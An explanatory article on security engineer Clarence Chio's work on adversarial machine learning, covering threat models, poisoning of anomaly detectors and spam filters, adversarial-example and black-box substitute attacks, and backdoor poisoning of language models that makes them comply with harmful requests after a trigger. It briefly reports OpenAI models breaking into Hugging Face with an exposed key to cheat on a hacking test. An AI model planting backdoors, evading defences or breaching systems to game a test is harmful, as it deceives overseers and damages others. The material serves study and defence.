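# Clarence Chio on Adversarial Machine Learning

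## Chio's central claim and his model of the attacker

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make learned models fail, and of how to prevent it. A learned model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Companies use them to block spam, detect malware, flag fraud and recognise images. Researchers have studied attacks on spam filters since at least 2004. Clarence Chio, a security engineer, presented the subject to hackers and working engineers, first in conference talks from 2015 and then in *Machine Learning and Security* (2018), a book he wrote with David Freeman. He argues that attackers can poison, evade and probe learned models, and that the people who build them too often overlook this.

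Chio earned two computer science degrees at Stanford, then worked at Shape Security, a company that protected websites from automated attacks. BruCON's speaker page for Clarence Chio (2017) lists talks in Moscow, Tokyo, Toronto, Shanghai and Vienna in 2015 and 2016, and one at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas. He founded and co-chaired the AI Village, DEF CON's gathering for AI security, and co-founded Unit21, which makes software against financial crime, according to RSA Conference's speaker page *Clarence Chio*. He also co-founded Coverbase, which assesses the risks businesses take on from their suppliers, and is now its chief executive. He teaches courses on AI and security at the University of California, Berkeley, according to SecurityInfoWatch's author page *Clarence Chio*.

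### Classifiers and how engineers score them

The simplest target for the attacks Chio describes is a classifier, which takes an input, such as an email, and gives it a label, such as "spam" or "legitimate". Engineers collect examples with known labels, called the training data, and a learning algorithm, rather than a person, works out a rule that fits them.

The algorithm needs each email as a list of numbers, called features, which might record whether a certain word occurs or how many links there are. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) represents an input as a vector *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) of features and a classifier as a function *h* that maps each vector to a label. With only two features, every possible email would be a point on a sheet of paper, and the classifier would be a line across the sheet, called the decision boundary, with spam on one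 side. Real filters have thousands of features, so nobody can draw the boundary, but it still separates the emails labeled spam from the rest.

A filter that flags a legitimate email has produced a false positive. One that lets spam through has produced a false negative. Engineers usually sum up both kinds of error in two figures:

- precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives), the share of flagged messages that really are spam
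- recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives), the share of all spam that the filter flags

A spam filter might check 1,000 emails, 240 of which are spam. If it flags 200 emails and 180 of them are spam, its precision is 180/200, or 90%. It missed 60 spam messages, so its recall is 180/240, or 75%.

Both figures predict the filter's performance only if future email resembles the email in the test set. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, call this the stationarity assumption. They regard violations of it as the fundamental vulnerability of learning algorithms, because an attacker can violate it on purpose. If a spammer discovers which words the filter associates with legitimate mail and puts them into every message, recall on the engineer's test set will still be 75%, but recall on that spammer's messages could be close to zero.

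### "Any motivated attacker"

In 2016 Chio introduced Deep-pwning, a tool for testing models against attack. His best-known claim is in the tool's README, quoted in the blog post *Metasploit for Machine Learning*. Chio wrote that "any motivated attacker can bypass any machine learning system" given "enough information and ...", and said this was no exaggeration.

If "enough" means "as much as it takes", the claim can't be disproved, because any attacker who fails can be said to have had too little information or stopped too soon. The claim is then also trivially true, because practically every classifier already makes mistakes. The filter in the example above lets through one in four spam messages even when nobody is attacking it, so someone with their own copy would only have to keep trying messages until one got through.

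The strong reading is that real attackers can get past the systems companies run, using information an outsider can realistically obtain and spending no more effort or money than the attack is worth. That could well be false of a particular system, and finding out takes experiments.

Chio was more careful elsewhere. In the abstract of his August 2016 DEF CON talk, *Machine Duping 101*, he described "most deep learning systems" (those that use neural networks with many layers) as open to "any patient attacker with a good understanding of the system". This version covers "most" systems instead of "any" system, and it requires the attacker to know the target well. It is the better of the two claims because it could be refuted.

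Theorists have tried to quantify "enough". Huang and colleagues describe a problem, first posed by Lowd and Meek, in which an attacker has a message that the filter blocks. Using a limited number of test messages, the attacker must find a version that gets through while staying as close as possible to the original. Huang and colleagues showed that the number of test messages needed grows only polynomially with the number of features if one of the classifier's two regions is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. The attacker does not need to reconstruct the whole decision boundary. This result seems to support Chio's claim, but it depends on how one measures closeness, and for some measures they showed that no efficient search by queries exists.

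In practice, a spam filter may have hundreds of thousands of word features, and then even a polynomial number of queries is far too many. Attackers also can't enter feature values directly into the filter. They have to write an email that produces those values, and such an email may not exist. But a spammer can stop searching after finding a version that is good enough, even if it isn't the closest one.

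For some learners, "enough" is impractically large. Huang and colleagues mention an anomaly detector that accepts any data point within a sphere around the average of its past data. If the detector never discards old data, the number of points an attacker must control grows exponentially with the distance they want to move the sphere. The drawback is that the detector also adapts less and less to legitimate changes in the data. Even so, an attacker with plenty of information and a realistic amount of time might fail to move the sphere very far.

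Chio's recommendation to engineers makes sense even if his grand claim is close to a truism. In both the README and the DEF CON abstract, he asks them to measure a model's "malleability" in an adversarial setting alongside its precision and recall. As the earlier spammer example shows, a filter's recall on ordinary spam is a poor guide to its recall on spam written to beat it.

Malleability has no standard formula because a model's resistance to attack depends on who is attacking, whereas its recall on a given test set is a single number. Huang and colleagues propose measuring how far an attacker with a fixed number of queries can reduce the effort needed to evade the model. That would give a usable figure, but only for one kind of attacker at a time.

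Chio and Freeman's 2018 book is calmer in tone than the README. In the chapter "Adversarial Machine Learning," they warn readers not to be alarmist and acknowledge that such attacks had rarely been seen in the wild. They still hold that designers have a duty to build in safeguards beforehand where information security, national sovereignty or human lives are at stake. Their argument rests on the size of the possible harm and doesn't require every system to be breakable.

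### The grid and the ladder

Measuring resistance to attack therefore requires a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Chio's 2016 slides present a threat model in three parts: a grid of attack types, a scale of attacker knowledge, and a chart that combines goals with knowledge.

The grid has two axes. The first separates causative attacks, which change what a model learns by tampering with its training data, from exploratory attacks, which leave the model unchanged. Causative attacks are commonly called poisoning. Exploratory attacks include evasion, where the attacker crafts an input the model gets wrong, and probing, where the attacker studies the model's outputs to learn about the model or its training data. The second axis separates targeted attacks, aimed at one or a few inputs, from indiscriminate ones.

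These terms come from the academic literature, and Huang and colleagues give the distinction between causative and exploratory a precise form by describing a game:

1. The defender picks a learning algorithm *H*.
2. The attacker picks two procedures, *A*(train) for corrupting the training data and *A*(eval) for corrupting the inputs that the finished model will meet.
3. *H* produces a classifier *f* from the corrupted training data.
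4. *f* labels the corrupted inputs, and one compares its answers with the true labels.

In an exploratory attack the attacker does without *A*(train), so *f* is exactly the classifier that the defender would have had anyway.

The table below uses Chio's layout, with examples from Huang and colleagues. Both causative examples concern SpamBayes, an email filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail.

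| | Causative | Exploratory |
|---|---|---|
| **Targeted** | The attacker sends spam full of words likely to occur in one expected email, such as a competitor's order. After retraining, the filter blocks that email. | A spammer tries variants of one blocked message and sends a close variant that gets through. |
| **Indiscriminate** | The attacker sends spam containing a whole dictionary. After retraining, the filter blocks legitimate mail of all kinds. | Chio: "n/a" |

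Chio probably left the last cell empty because an attacker who cannot change the model cannot make it worse for everyone. That is true, but the definitions of Huang and colleagues do allow attacks in this cell. They define an indiscriminate attacker as one with a flexible goal, such as "any false negative". A criminal who generates thousands of malware variants and releases whichever ones the detector misses has this goal and never tampers with the training data. However, Huang and colleagues do not present a specific attack as the standard example for this cell, and the attack they label indiscriminate in their SpamBayes study is causative.

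They also have a third axis, the kind of harm, which the grid lacks. In an integrity attack, something harmful gets through as a false negative. In an availability attack, the model makes so many errors that it becomes useless. In a privacy attack, the attacker extracts confidential information, for instance about the people whose records are in the training data.

The omission matters because poisoning can serve opposite goals. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes is an availability attack. It makes the filter block so much good mail that the user turns it off, which lets the spam through. In another of their studies, Huang and colleagues used an integrity attack, poisoning a detector of unusual network traffic so that it would overlook a later flood of traffic meant to knock a service offline. A defender who watches for a jump in false positives would notice the first attack but miss the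 second.

Chio ranks attackers by how much they know about a model, from those who see only its outputs (a black box) to those who have its full details (usually called a white box). The chart plots this knowledge against the attacker's goals, because the difficulty of an attack depends on both. Making an image classifier give some wrong answer is easier than making it give a particular wrong answer, and both are easier when the attacker has the model's full details.

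To decide how much a defender should assume the attacker knows, Huang and colleagues start from Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not rest on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. They advise designers to assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. Features are harder to hide than they look, since many are standard for their task. Training data is easier to hide, as organisations often protect user data anyway. But an attacker who knows the algorithm, the features and all the data can rebuild the classifier exactly, and they warn that planning for such an attacker may be too pessimistic. Chio's claim assumes an attacker with "enough information". If that means knowing everything, the claim is easy to defend but no longer describes most attackers.

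### Four dimensions instead of one ladder

A ladder also has the problem of ranking all attackers in a single order. If one attacker knows a malware detector's algorithm but none of its training data, and another has the data but not the algorithm, it isn't clear who ranks higher. Suciu and colleagues found the same confusion in the research literature, where a "black-box" attacker in one paper knew every feature the model used and in another had only the raw data. Their example of a realistic target is a commercial malware detector with a publicly known architecture and private training data. Anyone could guess some of its features, such as the system calls a program makes, but the vendor keeps others secret, such as a reputation score for the file.

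They replace the ladder with four separate dimensions, which spell FAIL:

- **Features:** which of the model's features the attacker knows
- **Algorithm:** which learning algorithm the attacker uses to prepare the attack, which may differ from the victim's
- **Instances:** which labelled training examples the attacker has
- **Leverage:** which features the attacker can change

An attacker who lacks the right features or algorithm has to practise on an approximation of the target, and attacks that work on the approximation may fail on the target. If the training examples are wrong, the attacker may exploit gaps that exist only in the practice model and so overestimate the chance of success.

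Leverage concerns which features an attacker can change, rather than what the attacker knows. An attacker could know every detail of the malware detector and still be unable to alter the reputation score that identifies the file as malicious. Huang and colleagues make a similar point about email, where a spammer has complete control over the text but not over the message's route or the information that mail servers add. Suciu and colleagues note that features the attacker cannot change sometimes cancel out the effect of those the attacker has changed.

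The most serious gap in Chio's formula, "enough information and time", is that it leaves out the attacker's control over the features. No amount of information or time will help an attacker who cannot change the features that matter. A determined attacker can sometimes change them indirectly, perhaps by first building up a good reputation for a file, but then the claim is about persistence in general rather than a weakness of machine learning.

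When Suciu and colleagues limited attackers along these dimensions, an existing evasion attack was less effective than earlier work had suggested, but their own targeted poisoning attack remained practical against four applications. Realistic limits therefore weaken some attacks much more than others, and a single claim about "any" system hides this difference.

### Present usage, and Chio since 2018

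The US standards institute NIST now publishes a common vocabulary for the field. The latest edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), has co-authors from Cisco and from the American and British government institutes for AI safety and security. The field has grown greatly since Chio's talks. In slides about the new edition, Vassilev reports a search that returned more than 11,354 papers from 2021 to July 2024. He also lists the edition's additions on generative AI, including prompt injection, AI agents and supply-chain attacks.

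Chio's grid can classify prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that a language model reads, and the model follows them. The attack is exploratory because it leaves the model unchanged. His ladder is less useful here, since the attacker may need to know almost nothing about the model's internals. The attacker needs a way to get text in front of the model, which is again leverage. Supply-chain attacks are harder to place on the grid. An attacker who plants a doctored model where developers will download it changes what they run, perhaps without touching their training data.

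Chio has said little in public about attacks on models in recent years, and his recorded views on them date mainly from 2015 to 2018. The Floating Questions podcast episode *Clarence Chio* already presents the DEF CON talks as an early part of his career. He now focuses on the risk that companies take on from outside suppliers. In a March 2026 article for Information Security Buzz, he called such "delegated trust" the largest attack surface in modern security. His examples include AI services, because they take in sensitive data, pass it on to other services and change quickly. He worries there about where the data goes and does not discuss poisoning or evasion. That same month he argued on another podcast that AI tends to amplify whatever processes an organisation already has, according to the host's summary in TechSpective (2026).

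Chio made a similar claim about firewalls in Third Party Threat Hunters' *Beyond Questionnaires* (2026), a podcast interview about supplier risk. He said that the most motivated attackers will get through however strong a firewall is, so companies need several layers of defence and a way to notice intruders once they are inside. The older README sentence made the same claim about the model, but without the practical conclusion.

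In July 2026, days before the interview, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on a test of their hacking skills (also reported by Security Conversations, 2026). Chio believed OpenAI's account but thought it was partly marketing. He was struck by how ordinary the method was. By his account, the models had found a working access key that someone had left exposed. An attacker with such a key doesn't need to fool a classifier, and Chio said that the most common ways in are usually the most obvious ones.

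## How attackers poison the data a model learns from

Chio discussed anomaly detectors in two 2015 talks, *Detecting Network Intrusions With Machine Learning-Based Anomaly Detection Techniques* at the PHDays conference in Moscow and *Making & Breaking Machine Learning Anomaly Detectors in Real Life* at BSidesLV in Las Vegas. These programs learn what normal network traffic looks like and raise an alarm when traffic departs from it. In both talks, he analyzed how attackers poison these detectors and discussed proposed defenses. Normal traffic changes over time, so operators keep retraining their detectors on recent traffic, which lets anyone who can send traffic through the network influence the training data. The misleading data an attacker sends for this purpose is called chaff.

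### A detector with a moving centre

Suppose a detector monitors a single number and sounds an alarm for any value more than 10 away from a running centre. The centre starts at 0, and each value that doesn't set off the alarm moves it a tenth of the way towards that value. An attacker wants to send a value of 25, which would set off the alarm.

The attacker first sends chaff exactly 10 above the centre. The detector accepts it, and the centre moves up by 1. The next chaff point can be 11, the one after that 12, and so on. After 15 chaff points, the centre is at 15 and the detector accepts the value of 25.

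This assumes that nobody else is using the network. If one ordinary value of 0 follows each chaff point, the chaff raises the centre from *c* to *c* + 1 and the ordinary value pulls it back to 0.9(*c* + 1). The centre settles into alternating between 9 and 10 and never passes 10, so the attack fails however long it goes on.

With two chaff points per ordinary value, the centre reaches 10.4 in the seventh round. The ordinary value of 0 is now more than 10 away, so the detector flags it and stops learning from it. Ordinary values then no longer pull the centre back, and after 19 chaff points in total the detector accepts the value of 25. Before that, three ordinary values set off false alarms, which give the operator a warning.

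An attacker who supplies half the data in this example fails even with complete information and unlimited time, which Chio's formula of "enough information and time" doesn't account for. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives limits on poisoning for detectors of this general kind, whether the attacker controls all the traffic or only part of it. It also covers detectors with a cap on their false positive rate. Such a cap would help here, because an operator who stopped retraining at the first false alarm would freeze the centre at 10.4, well short of 15.

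### How PCA recognises unusual traffic

Real detectors measure many quantities at once. Some use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. For example, traffic on two network links might rise and fall together during the day. If each measurement is a point on a chart, with one link on each axis, the points form a long, narrow cloud, and PCA finds the line that runs along it. A busy hour moves the point along the line, but a flood of traffic on only one link moves it away from the line, and the detector sounds an alarm if the distance is too large.

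With more links, several directions take the place of the line. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, a doctoral thesis, analyses a detector of this type for Abilene, an American research network. It measures traffic on 54 links, counting each direction separately, and the four main directions capture most of the variation. If the columns of a matrix *V* hold those directions, *m* is the average measurement and *x* is a new one, the detector computes the part of *x* that the directions leave unexplained:

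*r* = (*I* − *VV*ᵀ)(*x* − *m*)

It sounds an alarm when the squared length of *r* exceeds a threshold.

An attacker who plans to flood a victim along a network route can send bursts of extra traffic along that route during the week before. The bursts stretch the cloud of points in the direction of the future attack. PCA measures spread by squaring distances, so a few large bursts count heavily, and the line tilts towards them. When the real flood comes, much of it lies along the tilted line and adds little to *r*. The bursts work mainly by making traffic on that route more variable, though they also raise the average.

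### Chio's simulation

Chio tested this attack in a simulation, which he presented in slides for CODE BLUE, a security conference in Tokyo. He compared ordinary PCA with robust PCA, which uses medians instead of means. If five traffic readings are 9, 10, 10, 11 and 12, an attacker who changes the 12 to 1,000 raises the mean from 10.4 to 208, while the median stays at 10.

With 50% chaff in a single training period, attacks evaded ordinary PCA about 76% of the time and robust PCA about 14% of the time. Chio also tried a boiling frog attack, which spreads the poisoning over many retraining periods so that no single step looks abnormal. Over ten periods, this attack evaded ordinary PCA about 87% of the time and robust PCA about 38% of the time.

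Chio's slides give too little detail about the data and the design for anyone to repeat the test. For example, "50% chaff" could mean that half the training points were chaff or that chaff increased the volume of traffic by half. Readers would also need to know how many attacks each detector missed before poisoning, since the chaff can account only for the increase.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues had already published a better documented study of the same contest, *Antidote* (2009), which Nelson's thesis describes in detail. They trained the detector on one week of real Abilene traffic from August 2004 and tested it on the next week, simulating a flood on each of 144 routes in each of 2,016 five-minute windows. They chose these two weeks because ordinary PCA missed the fewest floods in them. Without chaff, it missed 3.67%.

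They gave the attacker three levels of knowledge. An uninformed attacker added chaff at random times. A locally informed attacker could see the traffic on one link and added chaff only when that link was busier than usual, in the amount

chaff = (current traffic − average traffic)^θ

where θ sets the strength of the attack. A globally informed attacker knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and could add chaff anywhere. When chaff raised the average traffic on the affected links by 10%, the locally informed attacker evaded ordinary PCA 28% of the time and the globally informed one 38%. Nelson considers global knowledge impossible in practice, but it turned out to be less valuable than one might expect. The calculated strategy for an all-knowing attacker put chaff only on the links of the route under attack, which is where a local attacker would put it anyway.

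Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) reported in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, an early summary of the work, that the obvious repair of letting PCA keep more directions does not protect the detector. Their eventual defence, ANTIDOTE, changes how the detector measures spread. It looks for directions that maximise the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the data from their median. It also centres the data on a type of median and uses medians to set the alarm threshold.

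| Test | Evasion of ordinary PCA | Evasion of robust PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Chio, one period, 50% chaff | 76% | 14% |
| Chio, ten periods | 87% | 38% |
| Nelson, one week, 10% more traffic, local knowledge | 28% | about half as much |
| Nelson, ten weeks, traffic growing 2% a week | over 50% | under 20% |

Robust PCA did better in both tests, and ANTIDOTE performed almost as well as ordinary PCA on clean data. In both, gradual poisoning was also more effective. To evade ordinary PCA half the time, Nelson's attacker had to raise traffic by about 18% in a single week, but an increase of 5% a week achieved the same in three weeks. Before each retraining, the detector discarded everything it had flagged, but it caught only about 5% of the chaff in the slower attacks.

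When attackers increased the chaff by 5% or 15% a week, ANTIDOTE rejected more and more of it, and evasion became less successful after a few weeks. Attackers who increased it by only 1% or 2% a week kept making slow progress. Chio's robust detector also did worse against the gradual attack than against the sudden one, though his figure of 38% is higher than Nelson's for the slow schedules. The difference can't be explained without knowing how fast Chio increased the chaff.

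Nelson's ten-week results are also limited because they come from simulated traffic whose general pattern never changes. The real data covered six months but varied so much that ordinary PCA often performed poorly from week to week even without an attack. He argues that a detector that fails under attack in ideal conditions will probably fail in realistic ones too. That is reasonable for ordinary PCA, but it gives less reassurance about how well ANTIDOTE would work over months of real traffic.

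### Poisoning a classifier

In their 2018 O'Reilly book *Machine Learning and Security*, Chio and Freeman work through a model poisoning attack on a binary classifier, which chooses between two labels, and then discuss attacker knowledge and defences. The attacker adds training examples that shift the classifier's decision boundary. If a service learns from what its users do, an attacker may only need to open an account to add those examples.

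How much an attacker needs to know depends on the goal. Nelson tested both of the attacks on SpamBayes described earlier. For the dictionary attack, which required no knowledge of the victim, he added 101 poisoned emails to an inbox of 10,000. When those emails contained every word the filter might encounter, it misclassified 96% of legitimate mail. When they contained the words in an ordinary spelling dictionary, it misclassified 18%. A list of 90,000 words from Usenet, an old system of online discussion groups, raised that to 37% because it included slang and common misspellings that the dictionary lacked.

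To block one expected email, the attacker has to guess what will be in it. An attacker who guessed half its words and used the same 101 messages got the filter to mark it as spam or "unsure" more than 90% of the time.

The attacker controlled only 1% of the messages, but those messages were huge. At 2% of the inbox, the emails with the spelling dictionary contained seven times as many words as all the original training mail combined. Excluding very long emails from the filter's training data would stop the crude version of this attack, but the attacker could then split the dictionary across more, shorter messages.

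### Where the defences fail

Chio recommended four defences in his slides. One is a fixed calibration set of trusted examples that the operator keeps out of training. After each retraining, the operator tests the model on this set and looks for a drop in performance.

Nelson tried a related defence on SpamBayes. He trained the filter with and without each new email, and rejected the email if including it made the filter noticeably worse on a set of test messages. This caught all the dictionary emails, but it also rejected about 3% of harmless messages, and the share of legitimate mail that the filter recognised fell from 98% to 95%. The defence rejected only 7% to 25% of the poisoned messages in the attack on a single expected email. The email under attack may look nothing like the test messages, in which case testing on them doesn't reveal the damage.

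A calibration set for network traffic has the same limitation. It reveals that a detector has stopped flagging floods on a particular route only if the set contains a flood on that route. It also goes out of date as traffic changes, and refreshing it from live traffic gives the attacker a chance to poison it.

Chio also suggested watching for an unusual number of points near the decision boundary. The blog post *decision boundary poisoning* (2017) credits this idea to Barreno and colleagues. This check would expose the attacker in the moving-centre example, who places every chaff point exactly at the limit. Even if it never caught a more careful attacker, it could force them to use more chaff. If they placed each point only 5 above the centre, it would move the centre by 0.5, so the attack would take 30 points instead of 15 on an empty network. With ordinary traffic mixed in, they would need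 three chaff points per ordinary value instead of two.

Replacing means with medians has the best experimental support of the four, but it fails once an attacker controls half the data, because they can then move the median as far as they like. If Chio's 50% chaff meant half of the training points, his robust detector was already at this limit. Nelson's globally informed attack was the strongest against ordinary PCA and the weakest against ANTIDOTE, because he had designed it to beat ordinary PCA. He leaves open what the best attack on ANTIDOTE would be, so the results may overstate how well ANTIDOTE works.

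Chio's last suggestion is to use machine learning to find useful features and thresholds, then write them into static rules. Chaff sent afterwards has no effect, since the rules do not learn. In the example, the centre would stay at 0 and a value of 25 would always set off the alarm. But if ordinary traffic grew to 12, every ordinary value would set it off too. Somebody would then have to update the rules using recent data, which the attacker may have poisoned. Static rules let an engineer examine each update, and they work best where normal behaviour changes slowly.

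Some operators use a drift detector, a separate program that signals when the data have changed so much that a model is out of date. An attacker may be able to target the detector too. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) study evasion and poisoning of drift detectors for malware classifiers, and they note that it had been unclear how such attacks affect a detector and classifier used together.

Another common approach is to filter out training data that looks odd, but attackers can plan for this too. If a filter removes points that lie far from all others, an attacker can place many poisoned points close together, so that each has plenty of neighbours. If it removes points far from the average of their class, the attacker can keep the poisoned points just inside the permitted distance. A filter that tests points one at a time may accept every poisoned point even if together they move the boundary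 a long way.

Filtering can still help. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) examined four standard defences for models that learn continuously and worked out when those defences resist rapid poisoning and when they allow it. An engineer therefore has to ask whether a defence suits the particular data and attacker.

### Poisoning language models

Companies train large language models on enormous amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of this text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so on that assumption they would be harder to poison.

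Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found otherwise in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger phrase. Here, the behaviour was producing gibberish. They built each poisoned document from the opening of a genuine one, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.

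They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, a score for how unpredictable the text is, by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

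This differs from the detector with a moving centre, where the attacker's share of the data determined the outcome. The difference is probably because ordinary values in that example pull the centre back against the chaff. Clean web pages almost never contain the trigger phrase, so they do little to counteract what the model learns about it from the poisoned pages. Clean text still offers some protection. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

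The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that shapes how a model responds to requests. At this stage, the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, the attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

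Chio's defences do not transfer easily to this setting. The poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger, so a calibration set won't reveal the backdoor unless it includes the trigger. Medians protect an overall estimate from being shifted by a minority, but a backdoor doesn't change ordinary behaviour. Souly and colleagues suggest filtering the data before training and searching the finished model for backdoors. Filtering should be fairly easy for pages of random tokens, but harder if the poisoned text reads like normal writing.

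Their experiments did not carry out a complete attack on a commercial chatbot. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complicated ones might need more examples. Developers also train a model further after its initial training on web text, partly to make it refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted with so few documents would survive that stage, and they describe earlier findings on the question as inconclusive.

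## How attackers evade and probe a trained model

Poisoning requires access to the training data. An attacker without that access can instead exploit the trained model's existing errors with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often slightly, so that the model misclassifies them. Chio's 2016 slides describe how to make one in three steps. The attacker runs an ordinary input through the model, works out which change to that input would raise the model's error, and scales the change up or down. A larger change fools the model more often, but people are also more likely to notice it.

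### Three ways to find the change

Chio lists three published methods for the second step, and each needs full details of some model. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change *r* that would make a model give an image *x* a label *l* of their choice. Nobody can solve this exactly for a typical neural network, so they had a computer minimise

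*c*|*r*| + loss(*x* + *r*, *l*)

The loss measures how far the model is from answering *l*, and *c* sets the weight given to the size of the change. The researchers found a barely visible change that caused a misclassification for every image and network they tried. They got AlexNet, an image classifier, to label a varied set of photographs "ostrich".

They described these blind spots as "pockets" that random sampling would rarely hit. Crafted changes with a standard deviation of 0.06, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, fooled a simple digit classifier every time. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still labeled about half of them correctly.

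This search is slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*J*(θ, *x*, *y*))

Here *J* is the loss, θ is the model's parameters and *y* is the correct label. For each pixel, the gradient ∇ₓ*J* gives how the loss would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The method keeps only the gradient's sign, so every pixel moves up or down by the same amount, ε, which is the scale in the last step of Chio's recipe. With ε at 0.25, a simple classifier got 99.9% of altered digits wrong. A more complex neural network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Changing each pixel in one photograph by 0.007, about the smallest change an ordinary image file can store, changed the label the model assigned to it.

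The third method changes a few pixels a lot. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues calculated how each pixel affects the model's score for every possible label. A pixel gets a rating above zero only if raising it increases the target label's score and lowers the combined score of the other labels. The rating is the product of those two effects. The attacker changes the highest-rated pixels until the model gives the target label. This succeeded 97% of the time on handwritten digits, altered 4% of the pixels on average and took less than a second per image.

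*Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) compares the three methods. The gradient step needs the least computing but makes relatively large changes, while the other two are stealthier. Any of them can fail on a particular input.

They also point out that altered malware must still run and do its damage. The gradient step is therefore a poor fit for much of the security work Chio cares about, since a malware author can't change every feature of a program by a tiny amount. Changing a few features is more realistic if the attacker controls the right ones.

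### Why many small changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a spam filter has 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.05 or −0.05, and a spammer can change each feature by 0.1. By moving every feature in the direction that lowers the score, the spammer reduces it by 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 5. If the filter converts scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function, a message's score could drop from 3 (95% likely to be spam) to −2 (12%). With only 10 features, the score would drop by 0.05, which would barely change the probability.

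Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that changing each of *n* features by ε can move the score by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of the weights. The total effect grows with *n* even though the change to each feature stays the same. In a linear model, the gradient's signs either all match those of the weights or are all opposite, so the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues finds the worst possible change exactly.

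The example also shows why random noise is much weaker. If the spammer chose each direction by coin toss, most changes would cancel out and the typical shift would be about 0.16 instead of 5. The same example shows that the weakness isn't limited to deep learning. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell 3s from 7s, and their attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

Having many features makes the attack possible but doesn't guarantee that it will work. A shift of 5 matters only if ordinary scores are fairly close to the boundary. If spam typically scored 50, the filter would still catch it.

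The argument is also weaker for deep networks, which are linear only within small regions of the input space. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that these networks behave linearly enough near an ordinary input for the same reasoning to apply. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by tracing the path from an image to its adversarial version. The path crossed many linear regions, and paths in the direction of the gradient step tended to cross more than paths in random directions, so linearity can't be the whole reason the one-step attack works on deep networks.

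### Attacking a model through its answers

Companies rarely publish their models' parameters, so an outside attacker often can't calculate these gradients. In his slides, Chio suggests guessing the kind of model from its task. For images, a sensible guess is a convolutional network, which scans a picture for local patterns. The attacker can then craft adversarial examples on their own model and rely on transferability, the tendency of an example made for one model to fool another.

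Adversarial examples made for one model often fool others, but the success rate varies widely. Among the digit classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues tested, it ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of models. Some examples also fooled models trained on entirely separate data. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), which Chio's slides cite, found that examples also transfer between models built with different learning techniques.

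An attacker can improve the odds by training a substitute model, a copy that learns from the target's answers. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this without seeing the target's parameters, its training data or even its confidence in each answer:

1. Collect a few typical inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Send them to the target and record the labels it returns.
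3. Train a substitute on those labels.
4. Use the substitute to find, for each image, a direction in which its answer is sensitive, and create a new image a small step that way.
5. Send the new images to the target, add them to the collection and train again.

Each round doubles the collection, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. The attacker then applies the gradient step to the substitute and sends the results to the target. The choice of images matters, because substitutes trained on random noise failed to learn.

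Papernot and colleagues first attacked a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company that offered deep learning as an online service. They started with 150 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and built a substitute model that read 81% of digits correctly. The target misclassified 84% of the substitute's adversarial examples. They started again with 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad. The new substitute was only 67% accurate, but the target still misclassified 79% of its adversarial examples.

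A poor copy can therefore be good enough. Trail of Bits' *PrivacyRaven Has Left the Nest* (2020), which introduces a software library for privacy attacks, distinguishes between copies made for accuracy and for fidelity. Someone stealing a model to avoid paying for it wants accuracy, but someone trying to evade it benefits more from fidelity because a faithful copy makes the same mistakes as the original.

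Against classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, Papernot and colleagues tried two kinds of substitute, a neural network and the simpler logistic regression. The percentages are the share of adversarial examples that the target got wrong:

| Queries | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
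| 2,000, refined method | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

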